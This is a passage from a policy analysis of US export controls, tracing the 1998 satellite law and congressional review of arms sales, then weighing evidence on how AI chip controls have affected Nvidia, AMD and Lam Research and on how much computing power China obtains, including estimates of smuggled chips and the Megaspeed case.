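Commerce officials had warned of a veto, but Clinton signed the bill after negotiators dropped a House ban on all satellite exports to China. Clinton (1998), in *Statement on Signing the Strom Thurmond National Defense Authorization Act*, said he was "strongly opposed" to the satellite transfer and urged Congress to reverse it before March. To soften the process, he told agencies to keep to Commerce's timetables where the law allowed, but he could not reverse the transfer himself.

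### The cost of a munitions licence

Commerce had 90 days to act on an application and weighed trade as well as security. The State Department had no deadline, assigned fewer people to the work and looked mainly at security and foreign policy. Its rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), also required approval for much of the technical discussion that comes before a sale. For launches outside NATO countries and other close allies, the 1999 law made companies pay for Defense Department monitors.

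In an Air Force Research Laboratory survey, companies reported that the State Department had denied under 1% of their license applications from 2003 to 2006. Yet they attributed $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales over those four years to ITAR licensing, mainly because of delays. The losses equaled about 17% of their actual foreign sales but only about 1% of their total revenue, since the American government and American customers bought most of their products. Compliance cost the industry another $49 million a year. This was about 1% of foreign sales for the largest contractors and almost 8% for small suppliers.

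A later survey, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014), estimated lost sales at $988 million to $2 billion from 2009 to 2012. Of the 995 exporters it covered, 35% reported losing sales, and most of those lost less than $2 million each. Both surveys relied on the companies' own estimates. Companies that wanted looser rules had a reason to blame licensing for contracts they might have lost anyway, although the 2007 figure left out opportunities they never pursued.

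### Satellites without American parts

Foreign companies also needed American permission to sell a satellite containing an American part on the munitions list, even if the seller was French and the buyer Chinese. European manufacturers therefore had a reason to stop buying American parts. In 2002 the French company Alcatel Space began marketing an "ITAR-free" satellite, which customers could launch on cheap Chinese rockets. The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry* reported that Alcatel's market share rose from around 10% in 1998 to over 20% in 2004.

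The best-selling of these satellites, the Spacebus 4000, turned out to contain controlled American parts. From 2001 to 2003, the American supplier Aeroflex shipped 100 custom chips for it to France, and some were later launched from China, according to SpaceNews. Alcatel's successor, Thales Alenia Space, eventually acknowledged that American suppliers had been misclassifying parts since about 2000, and it dropped the label in a statement published by SpaceNews. Hoffner writes that the company had scrapped the product line by 2013.

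This weakens the claim that the law created a European industry that could do without American parts. But the law was not necessarily harmless, because customers who chose a satellite for its "ITAR-free" label still took their money to Europe. According to Hoffner's summary of the 2014 survey, 257 organisations said that export controls had encouraged foreign buyers to avoid American space products or design them out.

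### How much of the decline the law explains

Reformers based much of their case on the falling American share of the satellite market, though how far it fell depends on what one counts. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Satellite Export Control Rules must be updated*, a press release from a manufacturers' lobby group, gave the most dramatic figures.

| What is counted | American share before the law | American share afterwards |
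|---|---|---|
| Revenue from all satellites, including government ones (Air Force Research Laboratory) | 63% (1996–98) | 42% (2002–06) |
| Commercial communications satellites launched (Air Force Research Laboratory) | 84% (1994–98) | 65% (2002–06) |
| Commercial communications satellites in geostationary orbit (Air Force Research Laboratory) | 72% (1994–98) | 62% (2002–06) |
| Commercial communications satellites (The Space Review) | 83% | 50% |
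| Commercial satellites (Aerospace Industries Association) | 73% | 27% |

The second and third rows differ because only one includes satellites in low orbits. In the late 1990s the American companies Iridium and Globalstar launched large fleets of these satellites, mostly American-built, which raised the American share for a few years. Geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator, are a steadier measure of competitiveness. If only those are counted, the American share fell by 10 percentage points instead of 19.

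Timing also makes the comparison less clear. The industry records a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, usually two or three years after the order. Many of the satellites launched from 1996 to 1998 were therefore ordered while the State Department was still in charge. American companies had done well under munitions controls before, though Congress added more requirements in 1998.

Then the telecommunications boom collapsed. Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt, and another American company, Teledesic, cancelled its planned fleet. The slump was worldwide, but it reduced the American share because it hit American manufacturers harder than their rivals. European governments were also investing directly in their satellite companies, and had reasons to do so regardless of US export rules.

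Hoffner's strongest evidence is that the American share recovered while the law was still in force. It was returning to its earlier level by 2009 and reached 69% in 2013. American satellite manufacturing revenue rose 33% that year, against 8% worldwide, according to the Satellite Industry Association's *News & Resources*. But these totals include government satellites, so Pentagon orders could raise the American share without any new foreign customers. The share might also have been higher under looser rules.

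Estimates of lost sales give a rough idea of how much ITAR licensing contributed to the fall in American satellite revenue, from an average of $6.6 billion a year in 1996–98 to $4.2 billion in 2002–06. In a survey, companies blamed licensing for $588 million a year in lost sales, which would explain about a quarter of the $2.4 billion drop even if every lost sale had been a satellite. The Space Review put the losses at $2.5 billion to $6 billion over about seven years, including contracts that companies had not bothered to bid for. Adding the annual equivalent to the survey figure would explain between 39% and 60% of the drop, but would count some sales twice.

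*Statement by AIA President & CEO Marion C. Blakey*, from the Aerospace Industries Association, claims $21 billion in lost revenue from 1999 to 2009, an annual rate more than three times that in the 2007 survey. That is hard to reconcile with what the companies themselves reported, unless nearly all the lost revenue came from contracts they never tried to win.

Some losses are easier to trace to the law. The Space Review cited Arabsat, which chose the European company Astrium over its usual American supplier in 2003, mainly because it feared licensing delays. It also cited Telesat Canada, which chose Astrium too. Chinese operators ordered more than six satellites from European and Israeli companies after 1999 and none that were subject to American export rules. American companies did lose sales because of the law, but it probably caused less than half of the decline that reformers attributed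 to it.

The evidence on new products is mixed too. The Air Force Research Laboratory found that American manufacturers had introduced no new basic satellite model since 1999, while European ones had introduced three in the previous five years. But company-funded research at the American space companies it surveyed grew by about 32% from 2003 to 2006. In the 2014 survey, 100 organisations said that export controls had changed their research spending. One asked, "why develop products with limited customers?" This is the incentive effect economists found among French exporters. The 2014 survey does not show how much research the industry lost overall.

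### Fourteen years to undo it

Members of Congress tried to loosen the satellite controls in 2000, 2001 and 2004, but failed each time. The controls were loosened only after Congress asked the executive for a formal study. The Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) reported that ordinary communications satellites were no longer critical to national security and that other countries sold equivalents. Satellites and their parts were the only goods with civilian uses that the law forced onto the munitions list. The President could ease controls on everything else as a technology became common.

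The finding is more credible because the State Department was recommending a change that would give part of its own jurisdiction to Commerce, though officials have an obvious interest in recovering a power that Congress has taken away. The two departments still wanted controls. They warned that even basic satellites could help a less advanced military with communications or jamming, and argued that Commerce licences could manage the risk.

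Congress returned the power in the defence act for 2013, more than fourteen years after Clinton had asked it to. Commerce took over export controls on many satellites in November 2014. The new law kept an effective ban on satellite exports to China, North Korea and state sponsors of terrorism. A president could waive it case by case after notifying Congress, but SpaceNews reported in December 2012 that no president had sought such a waiver since 1998. Congress was willing to ease trade with allies once the evidence had built up, but not with China.

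### Arms sales and the end of the legislative veto

Congress left decisions on arms sales to the President but gave itself a chance to object. In 1974, amid a surge of sales to the Persian Gulf, it required advance notice of large sales and allowed itself to block them by concurrent resolution, which needs only a simple majority in each house and does not go to the President. The Arms Export Control Act of 1976 kept this power.

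Congress nearly used it in 1981, when President Reagan proposed selling AWACS radar planes to Saudi Arabia. The House voted against the sale 301 to 111. The Senate allowed it 52 to 48, after Reagan promised in writing to attach conditions. If three senators had switched sides, Congress would have blocked the sale.

Two years later the Supreme Court took this power away in an immigration case. Jagdish Chadha had stayed in the United States after his student visa expired, and immigration officials had agreed not to deport him. The law let either house of Congress cancel such a decision, and the House did. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Court ruled that this was lawmaking, which the House could not do without the Senate and the President. Two weeks later the Court upheld a ruling that applied the same principle to a veto by both houses together.

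In 1986 Congress therefore replaced the concurrent resolution in the arms-sales law with a joint resolution, which the President can veto. For most countries, the executive can legally go ahead with a sale if Congress doesn't block it within 30 days, including days in recess. For NATO members and several other allies, the period is 15 days.

### Vetoes and informal holds

The effect of *Chadha* was clear by the spring of 1986, when Reagan proposed selling missiles to Saudi Arabia. The Senate voted 73 to 22 and the House 356 to 62 to block the sale, which would have been enough to stop it before *Chadha*. Reagan vetoed the resolution but, because of the opposition in Congress, removed shoulder-fired Stinger missiles from the package. The Senate then fell one vote short of overriding the veto, 66 to 34, and the sale went ahead without the Stingers.

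In May 2019 President Trump used an emergency clause to skip the review period for 22 arms sales worth about $8 billion, mainly to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Congress passed three resolutions against the sales. Trump vetoed all three, and no override attempt won more than 46 votes in the Senate. As of August 2024, Congress had never blocked an arms sale with a joint resolution of disapproval (Kerr 2024, *Arms Sales*).

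Congress can also pass an ordinary law to block or change a sale at any time before delivery, as the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2019) notes. In 1985 Congress barred an arms sale to Jordan for several months unless Jordan entered direct peace talks with Israel. Reagan signed that law, and early the next year he shelved the sale.

Most of the bargaining happens before the 30 days begin. By custom, the State Department first shows a proposed sale to the chairman and the senior minority member of the foreign affairs committee in each house. If one of them objects, the department usually waits while it answers questions or changes the terms. Turkey asked for new F-16 fighters in 2021, for example, but senior members of Congress held up the sale. The department did not send the formal notice until January 2024, after Turkey had approved Sweden's entry into NATO.

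These holds have no legal force. Senator Bob Menendez had held up sales of guided bombs to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates for about a year when Trump used the emergency clause to bypass his hold. In February 2025 the administration sent Congress formal notice of arms sales to Israel while Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, still had a hold on them. Holds give Congress influence mainly when an administration wants to stay on good terms with the committees.

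### What carries over to AI chips

The satellite law shows how long a statute can last after the executive has turned against it. The defence bill's chip ban is more flexible, since BIS could reportedly change the performance threshold after 18 months. Congress took a similar approach to computers in the defence act for 1998, which required exporters to notify the government before sending computers above a set speed to China, Russia and other countries. The President could raise the limit after reporting to Congress and waiting 180 days, which Congress later cut to 60. Presidents raised it repeatedly, from 2,000 million to 190,000 million operations per second by early 2002. A statute can therefore keep up with fast-changing technology if it lets the executive change the threshold, though the chip ban's 18-month wait is much longer than the one for computers.

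The satellite law did much of its commercial damage in sales to friendly countries. About 73% of American space exports went to allies, and companies needed munitions licences for those sales too. The ban in the AI OVERWATCH Act covers China and a few other adversaries, so a French or Japanese buyer would have no new reason to avoid Nvidia. The old quotas in the AI Diffusion Rule more closely resembled the satellite law because they reached most of the world.

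Two other measures in the defence bill carry more of that risk. The MATCH Act's reach into allied countries would give companies such as ASML a reason to design products without American parts, as Alcatel tried to do. Allied buyers who disliked the Chip Security Act's tracking feature might look for chips without it.

That buyer would have fewer alternative suppliers than a satellite operator did. In 2006 five companies dominated the market for large communications satellites, and two of them were European, with comparable products and government support. Nvidia's position in AI chips is far stronger, and its most important foreign rival, Huawei, is in China. The satellite case is therefore a poor guide to how many sales Nvidia would lose in Europe, but a better one to how China would respond. Chinese satellite operators turned to other suppliers, and the state developed its own model, the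 DFH-4, which it later sold to Nigeria and Venezuela.

Arms-sales review would probably be weaker if applied to chips. Fighter jets take years to build, so Congress has time to legislate before delivery, and a buyer may accept new conditions to keep its place in the queue. A company with chips in stock can ship them within weeks of receiving a licence. Chip buyers are also mostly companies, whereas arms buyers are mostly governments that want good relations with Washington for other reasons.

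Committee leaders would also need BIS to show them applications early and wait for their answer. The State Department and Congress took years to build that custom, and the June amendment does not require it. Committee leaders might still have had time to act on the H200, because the first approved chips went unshipped for about five months. An objecting chairman could have used that time to press for a smaller quantity or a different buyer.

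## Whether American firms have been slowed

Economists have good evidence that export controls have reduced American firms' sales. Their findings conflict on whether the controls have also reduced research, and hardly anyone has measured whether they have delayed products. Lost sales alone don't establish either effect, because a company that loses sales may keep up its research, or cut it and still finish its next product on time.

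### Suppliers with blacklisted customers

In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) studied American suppliers with a Chinese customer that BIS had put on an export blacklist. They compared each supplier with companies of similar size in the same industry that also sold to China but had no blacklisted customer. The comparison ran from three years before the listing to three years after.

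Investors reacted within days. Among 156 suppliers between 2010 and 2022, share prices fell about 2.5% more than standard market models predicted. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, for a combined loss of about $130 billion. The suppliers' revenue then fell by 8.6% and their workforce by 6.6%, relative to the comparison companies. Banks cut their term loans to affected suppliers, charged them higher interest and gave them less time to repay.

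Three years on, the suppliers had not gained a significant number of buyers in the United States or allied countries to replace the customers they lost. They had also pulled back from China more than the law required, ending 50% to 75% more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on any list. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that the suppliers feared those customers would resell the goods to a listed company or soon be listed themselves.

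This is strong evidence of lost sales, but it covers a different kind of control from the one on AI chips. The company accounts end in 2022, so they cover little of the period after that October's chip rule, and many of the suppliers made industrial machinery or ordinary electronics. The $130 billion is a fall in the suppliers' market value, not a cut in their research budgets. Crosignani and colleagues did not report research spending, but they found no significant fall in capital spending, which they take as a sign that the suppliers' long-term opportunities were mostly intact.

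Companies can also lose more than the banned sales. In *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a Census Bureau working paper, Basker and Kamal (2026) studied American exporters after the 2014 controls on Russia. The affected companies exported less of their other products, sold less to other countries, and had a lower average payroll.

*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) uses monthly trade records from 2017 to August 2024 to study four rounds of American controls on China. American chip exports to China fell by 21%, about as much as would be expected from an export tax of 4% to 7%. That figure leaves out most of Nvidia's sales, because trade records count goods where they ship from and TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. Taiwan was the only other exporter in the study whose sales of chips and equipment to China fell.

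For chipmaking equipment, by contrast, Bonnet and colleagues found no significant fall in American exports to China, while other countries' exports rose by 66% on average, or about $11 billion a year. American equipment makers may therefore have kept their Chinese sales but lost market share to European and Japanese competitors as the market grew.

### The forecasts of decoupling

The largest estimates of harm are forecasts. ITIF estimates that if American companies lost all their Chinese sales, their share of global chip sales after five years would be 38% instead of 48%, and the industry would spend $57 billion a year on research instead of $72 billion. It would also employ over 80,000 fewer people in the first year.

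Some of the assumptions behind these numbers are weak. ITIF assumed that American companies have the same share of the Chinese market in every type of chip, though it conceded that the share varies. As a result, memory accounts for $20 billion of the $77 billion in lost sales, even though South Korean companies dominate that business. ITIF also assumed that foreign rivals would take the lost sales because Washington would not use the foreign direct product rule. But Washington does use that rule for AI chips, so a foreign designer cannot simply order a substitute from TSMC and ship it to China.

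In an earlier and even gloomier forecast, Boston Consulting Group estimated that a complete ban on sales to Chinese customers would cost American chip companies 37% of their revenue, according to CSIS's *The Costs of U.S.-China Semiconductor Decoupling*. No such ban has been imposed, so neither forecast has been proved wrong. But the narrower controls had not produced a visible decline by 2024, when American companies had 50.4% of the world market by ITIF's count, slightly above their average for the previous decade.

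ITIF assumed that research spending would stay at 17.7% of revenue. It called this conservative because companies usually spend a smaller share on research when revenue falls, but Nvidia and the equipment maker Lam Research have not followed that pattern.

### Nvidia's accounts

The table follows Nvidia's financial years, which end in late January. From 2024 onward, research spending comes from *NVIDIA Corporation — Consolidated Financial Statements* and Chinese revenue from Nvidia's *Segment Information*, where revenue is grouped by where customers are headquartered. The Chinese figure in the first row is not comparable with the others because it uses an older method based on billing addresses.

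| Period | Total revenue | Revenue from China | Research spending | Research as share of revenue | H20 write-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2023 | $27.0 billion | $5.8 billion | $7.3 billion | 27% | None |
| Year to January 2024 | $60.9 billion | $12.3 billion | $8.7 billion | 14% | None |
| Year to January 2025 | $130.5 billion | $25.0 billion | $12.9 billion | 10% | None |
| Year to January 2026 | $215.9 billion | $19.7 billion | $18.5 billion | 9% | $4.5 billion |
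| Quarter to October 2026 | $115.8 billion | $2.4 billion (licensed chips only) | Under $9.2 billion | Under 8% | None |

The last row shows total operating expenses, which set an upper limit on research spending. The full-year Chinese figures need care because they include gaming chips and chips that a Chinese company bought for a data centre in another country.

Nvidia's sales to Chinese companies doubled in the year after BIS tightened its thresholds in October 2023, when the H20 chip was still legal to sell to them. Those sales fell by $5.4 billion in the year to January 2026, after the government restricted the H20 as well. Nvidia spent $5.6 billion more on research that year than the year before.

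Nvidia's quarterly accounts show no pause in research spending either. It spent $3.7 billion in the quarter before the H20 letter of April 2025 and $4.0 billion in the quarter when the letter arrived. Spending rose to $4.3 billion, $4.7 billion and $5.5 billion in the next three quarters, and to $6.3 billion in the quarter to April 2026.

Nvidia might still have spent more on research if it had kept the Chinese market. Fortune (2025) reported that in August 2025 Huang repeated his $50 billion estimate for that market. Nvidia's actual Chinese revenue was $19.7 billion, which suggests that it lost roughly $30 billion in sales, or somewhat more excluding gaming chips. Between the fiscal years ending in January 2025 and January 2026, its research spending grew by about 6.5 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. At that rate, another $30 billion of sales would have added about $2 billion to the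 $18.5 billion it spent on research. This assumes that Huang's estimate was right and that Nvidia had the chips to sell.

Nvidia's results in 2026 suggest that even this is too high. In August, the company forecast operating expenses of about $9.2 billion for the coming quarter and assumed no sales of data-centre chips to China. It then sold $2.4 billion of them there, and its operating expenses still came to $9.2 billion. For the following quarter it again assumed no such sales, yet forecast that expenses would rise to about $11 billion. A lasting change in Chinese sales could matter more, because a company doesn't rewrite its research plans within three months. But Nvidia has evidently been planning its research without counting on sales to China.

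### The H20 write-down

The clearest loss in Nvidia's accounts is the $4.5 billion charge it took in the quarter to April 2025 for H20 chips it had already made and supplies it had promised to buy. The charge exceeded its research spending that quarter. Nvidia later recovered a little of the money by selling about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China.

Much of this loss came from how the government imposed the restriction. The letter took effect at once, and Nvidia had designed the chip for China alone. If officials had published a rule with a few months' notice, Nvidia could have stopped ordering parts and sold down its stock. It might also have rushed chips to China before the deadline, which officials would have wanted to prevent. A statute that fixed its thresholds in advance would make write-downs like this less likely, even if it allowed fewer sales.

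### Companies that need China more

Nvidia is unusually rich and in an unusual boom, so AMD, which is smaller and depends more on China, is a somewhat harder test of whether export controls have slowed American firms. China supplied 24% of AMD's revenue in 2024, according to its annual report. When the government restricted the MI308 chip in April 2025, AMD took a charge of about $800 million, which pushed it into an operating loss for the second quarter. It still increased its research spending from $6.5 billion in 2024 to about $8 billion in 2025.

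Lam Research, a California company that makes machines for etching and coating chips, warned in October 2022 that the new controls would cost it $2 billion to $2.5 billion of revenue in 2023. China's share of its revenue fell from 31% in the year to June 2022 to 26% the year after. It then jumped to 42%, because Chinese factories bought large amounts of older equipment that the controls did not cover.

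Lam is also the better check on ITIF's assumption that research is a fixed share of revenue, because Lam's revenue fell. In the year to June 2024, a slump in the memory business cut its revenue by 14%, but it raised research spending by 10%, to $1.9 billion. Companies whose customers expect a new generation of machines every few years cannot easily stop work on the next one because of a bad year. That makes research less sensitive to a temporary loss of sales than ITIF's formula implies. A permanent loss might affect research more, but Lam has not yet had one.

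### Studies of research and patents

Studies of research spending after the October 2022 controls are consistent with the company accounts. CSIS sorted the 30 companies in a leading index of chip shares by what their executives had told investors about the controls. In the two years after the controls, the affected companies spent 68% more on research than in the two years before, while the others spent 27% more.

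It would be wrong to conclude that export controls encourage research, because the companies that BIS restricted sold AI chips, or the tools to make them, just as demand for AI surged. The index also lists companies that were still leaders in September 2024, so it would leave out any that the controls had badly damaged. CSIS's results for an earlier episode are more informative, because there was less of a boom to hide the effect. After the government blacklisted Huawei in 2019, affected and unaffected companies both raised research spending by about 30%, and patent filings rose by 21% at the affected companies and 12% at the rest.

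*The Implications of Semiconductor Export Controls* (Compton, 2026), an undergraduate thesis at the University of South Carolina, also found no significant effect of the 2022 controls on research spending. Its second measure, the value of patents and similar assets on company balance sheets, is a poor guide to innovation. American accounting rules generally keep a company's own research off the balance sheet, so these assets come mostly from buying other companies.

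Studies of the blacklists, by contrast, suggest that they harmed American firms. Anwar, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Export controls and innovation performance*, matched American suppliers of blacklisted Chinese companies with similar companies and found that the suppliers' innovation suffered. Liu, Ruan and Zheng (2025), in *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, a draft they call very preliminary, found that such suppliers' patents became less valuable and that other inventors cited them less. Part of the fall in citations might be harmless, since a Chinese company that stops buying from an American supplier may also stop building on and citing its patents, but this would not explain the fall in value.

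*Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper by Cao, De Nicola and colleagues (2024), found that when the United States imposed sanctions in a field of technology, American companies that had worked with Chinese collaborators produced fewer patents in it. These companies lost collaborators as well as customers, and money from other markets would not replace the collaborators. This may be the harm least visible in Nvidia's and AMD's accounts.

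These results are compatible. The blacklist studies describe the average supplier, which typically lost customers and could not replace them. The companies under the 2022 chip controls also lost customers, but other buyers were waiting. This suggests that a control harms a company's research more in a flat market than in a boom, and the AI chip market has been booming since the controls began.

Liu and colleagues, who studied the 2007 rule on exports to China, cite work by Clayton and others showing that companies under export controls talk more about domestic investment and research on investor calls. Executives may be describing real plans or reassuring shareholders about a lost market, so their statements are weaker evidence than their companies' spending.

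### Whether products came out later

Product dates are a more direct but rough test. On 18 March 2025, three weeks before the H20 letter, Nvidia announced that its Vera Rubin systems would arrive in the second half of 2026. By November 2026 they were shipping to CoreWeave, Google, Microsoft and others, according to secwatch.observer. Nvidia kept to the date even though it had lost most of its Chinese data-centre business and taken the write-down in the meantime. It had also begun shipping Blackwell Ultra, an improved version of the previous generation, in the quarter after the letter.

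The one well-known delay of the period came from a design flaw rather than export controls. In 2024 Nvidia had to correct the design of its first Blackwell chips because too many of them were faulty. Its annual report still lists the complexity of its new systems as a risk to production dates.

Changes in chip performance are harder to interpret than release dates. Del Sozzo et al. (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, describe the growth in the chips' computing and memory performance as impressive, but the legal processing score rose by a factor of 3.2 from the A100 to the H100 and by only 2.3 from the H100 to the B200. This slowdown is weak evidence of harm from the controls, even though the B200 came out after the first of them. Nvidia unveiled the B200 in March 2024, only 17 months after the October 2022 rule, and a chip of this kind takes years to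 design. Engineers had made most of the important choices before the controls could have affected the budget.

Because of the same lag, the good news about Vera Rubin is only limited evidence about whether the controls slowed Nvidia. The chip's design was well under way when the H20 letter arrived, so a cut in research in 2025 would have delayed a later chip. The generations after Rubin will be a better test, but measuring the effect would still require knowing what Nvidia would have built with Chinese revenue, and no other company is similar enough to serve as a comparison. No study seems to have compared product dates at smaller companies that depend on China to different degrees.

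### Whether other buyers took the chips

The effects on Nvidia have been mild largely because chips are in short supply. In November 2025 Colette Kress, then its finance chief, told investors that cloud companies had sold all their capacity and that Nvidia's installed chips were fully used, including the Ampere generation from 2020, TrendForce reported. When customers are still fully using five-year-old chips, Nvidia can usually find another buyer for a newer chip that it cannot sell to China.

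The parts were scarce too. SK Hynix said in October 2025 that customers had already claimed all the memory it would make in 2026, and Micron, the largest American memory maker, said in December that it had sold its entire 2026 output of high-bandwidth memory. TSMC was also short of capacity for advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. An H200 needs the same memory and packaging whether the buyer is Chinese or American.

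Some of the chips exported to China in this period would probably have gone to other buyers otherwise, but the amounts were small. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to October 2026, about 2% of its $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue. Even if every one had displaced a sale elsewhere, few American customers would have noticed. The displacement would become serious if Chinese companies bought most of the 879,000 BIS-approved chips while memory was still short.

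The H20 is a partial exception. Nvidia had already made the chips when the government stopped the sales, and even in a shortage it could resell only some of them, because customers elsewhere could buy much faster chips. Nvidia lost money on those H20s, and no American buyer got a better chip as a result. But once Nvidia stopped ordering H20s, it could use its share of TSMC's capacity for products that sold anywhere.

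### What the June shutdown cost

Anthropic lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 18 days in June 2026, the only case of a control on an American AI model in use. There appears to be no public figure for the revenue this cost the company. Legion LegalTech's lawsuit ended before any court assessed what the interruption had cost a customer.

Anthropic's loss of revenue was probably modest. It had released Fable 5 only three days before the order, so customers had little time to rebuild their products around it, and the order did not cover its older models. Eighteen days is about 5% of a year. If Fable 5 would have brought in 30% of Anthropic's revenue during that time, and no customer had switched to another Claude model, the company would have lost about 1.5% of a year's revenue. The 30% figure is illustrative. A customer whose service failed during those weeks could have lost far more, relative to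 its size, than Anthropic did.

The episode provides almost no evidence about whether Anthropic's later models will be worse, because it was brief and cut off American users as well as foreign ones. Anthropic also had to train a new safety filter. That may have taken time from other work, but the company may also have learned something about defending its models.

Lasting harm would more likely come from customers who now expect another order. A bank in Frankfurt might keep a second supplier ready or run an open-weight model on its own machines, and Anthropic would then get less of the bank's business for years. Comparing foreign and American customers' contract renewals after June would give some idea of whether this has happened. American customers lost access too, but the letter was aimed at foreigners, so they have more reason to fear another.

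## How much computing power China obtains

Export controls can slow Chinese AI only if they leave Chinese companies with less computing power than they would otherwise have. Those companies buy foreign chips legally, obtain smuggled ones, use chips in data centres abroad, and buy chips made in China. To add these up, analysts convert every chip into H100s:

**H100 equivalents = number of chips × (the chip's 8-bit speed ÷ the H100's 8-bit speed)**

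The ratios are close to those between the chips' legal processing scores. An H20 counts as about 0.15 of an H100, so 1.5 million H20s count as about 224,000 H100s.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by the analyst Aqib Zakaria, is the most complete count and mostly covers chips sold up to the end of 2025. It gives its estimates as ranges, each meant to contain the true figure with 90% probability.

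| Source of computing power | Central estimate (H100 equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips used remotely in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total is about 14% of the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide. Zakaria did not subtract chips that have since burned out.

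A second ChinaTalk article instead estimated how much computing power China's AI companies need, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The match is weak support, because the article's author admits to a good deal of guessing. A reader's comment under Zakaria's article cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing capacity at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If officials were counting 16-bit operations, that equals about 1.6 million H100s, not far from the 1.8 million total of Zakaria's first three rows.

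The table is a better guide to how much training China can do than to how many users it can serve, because its unit does not account for memory. An H20 reads from memory about 1.2 times as fast as an H100. Measured by memory speed, China's 1.5 million H20s would count as about 1.8 million H100s, eight times as many as in the table.

### Chips bought legally

Chinese companies bought about 198,000 A100s, equal in computing power to 62,000 H100s, before the first controls in October 2022. They obtained far more computing power afterwards from the A800, H800, H20 and AMD's MI308X, which were designed to fit under American thresholds and account for about 400,000 of the 460,000 H100 equivalents in this category. The early controls thus lowered the quality of the chips Chinese companies could buy but did not stop them from buying many.

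Zakaria's figures end before the first H200 deliveries. Nvidia's licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion in the quarter to October 2026. At $25,000 a chip, the price implied by several smuggling cases involving H100s, that is about 96,000 chips and the same number of H100 equivalents. The number could be much lower if the sales included whole servers.

BIS had approved far more chips, roughly 879,000. If all of them were H200s and reached Chinese buyers, they would add nearly a third to Zakaria's total. But Beijing admits H200s case by case, and James reported in August that most of each company's American-licensed allowance had to stay outside the mainland. A licensed sale to a Chinese company can therefore add to the computing power the company uses abroad rather than at home.

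### Estimates of smuggling

Smugglers don't report their sales, so every estimate is based on the cases that journalists or prosecutors have found and a guess at how much they missed. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made the first widely used estimate. It multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sold, and got about 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range from under 20,000 to almost 800,000.

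Zakaria took that figure, treated each chip as an H100, and added an estimate of 312,000 H100 equivalents for 2025. His estimate for that year had been 240,000, but he raised it by 30% because of one case, in which American prosecutors charged people linked to the server maker Super Micro in March 2026.

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives a higher total of 660,000 H100 equivalents through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch combined two estimates of this total. For the first, it listed publicly alleged cases of chips leaving legal supply chains, discounted them for false or exaggerated claims, and scaled them up on the assumption that investigators had found about a quarter of the traffic. This gave about 530,000. For the second, it looked at chips on sale in China. Like CNAS, it multiplied the number of sellers by sales per seller, then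 allowed for buyers who bypass the sellers, which gave about 700,000. The combined median is close to the higher estimate because both distributions have a long tail of very high values.

The detection rate of one quarter is the weakest number in the calculation. Epoch AI based it partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and considered rates from 10% to 80%. For the same known cases, a 10% detection rate implies eight times as much smuggling as an 80% rate.

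Two cases also make up almost nine-tenths of the list, which totals about 282,000 H100 equivalents. The Super Micro case accounts for 141,000 and the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed for 111,000. No court had established either quantity when Epoch AI wrote, and its model allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted nothing.

Epoch AI and Zakaria disagree more about which chips were smuggled than about how many. Epoch AI thinks that roughly half of those smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each of which provides more than twice the computing power of an H100. On either account, smuggling probably gave China about as much computing power as legal purchases did, or more. Zakaria notes that Nvidia would not service large clusters of smuggled chips, and nobody outside China knows how well other engineers can repair them.

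### Megaspeed as alleged, denied and charged

Megaspeed rents out computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, but that Nvidia had found only about 86,000 when it inspected Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI bases its figure on the difference of about 50,000 chips. This gap doesn't prove smuggling, since some chips may have been in storage or in transit, but those explanations seem unlikely to account for so many.

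The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, according to The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026). The department asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month.

Megaspeed denied the allegations and said that inspections over six months by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found "no evidence" of illegal transfers, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Nvidia also said that investigators had "debunked" the claims in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with its decision that year to stop selling to the company. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reported that in November 2026 Megaspeed hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive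 census" of its chips. A credible census could establish the size of the gap, though chips could still be moved after the count.

In February 2025, Singapore began its own investigation into whether companies had made false declarations about where servers were going. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) reports that police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive, had committed an offence over the declarations. They concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information about her role, and barred her from returning to Singapore. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people was still open on 12 November 2026.

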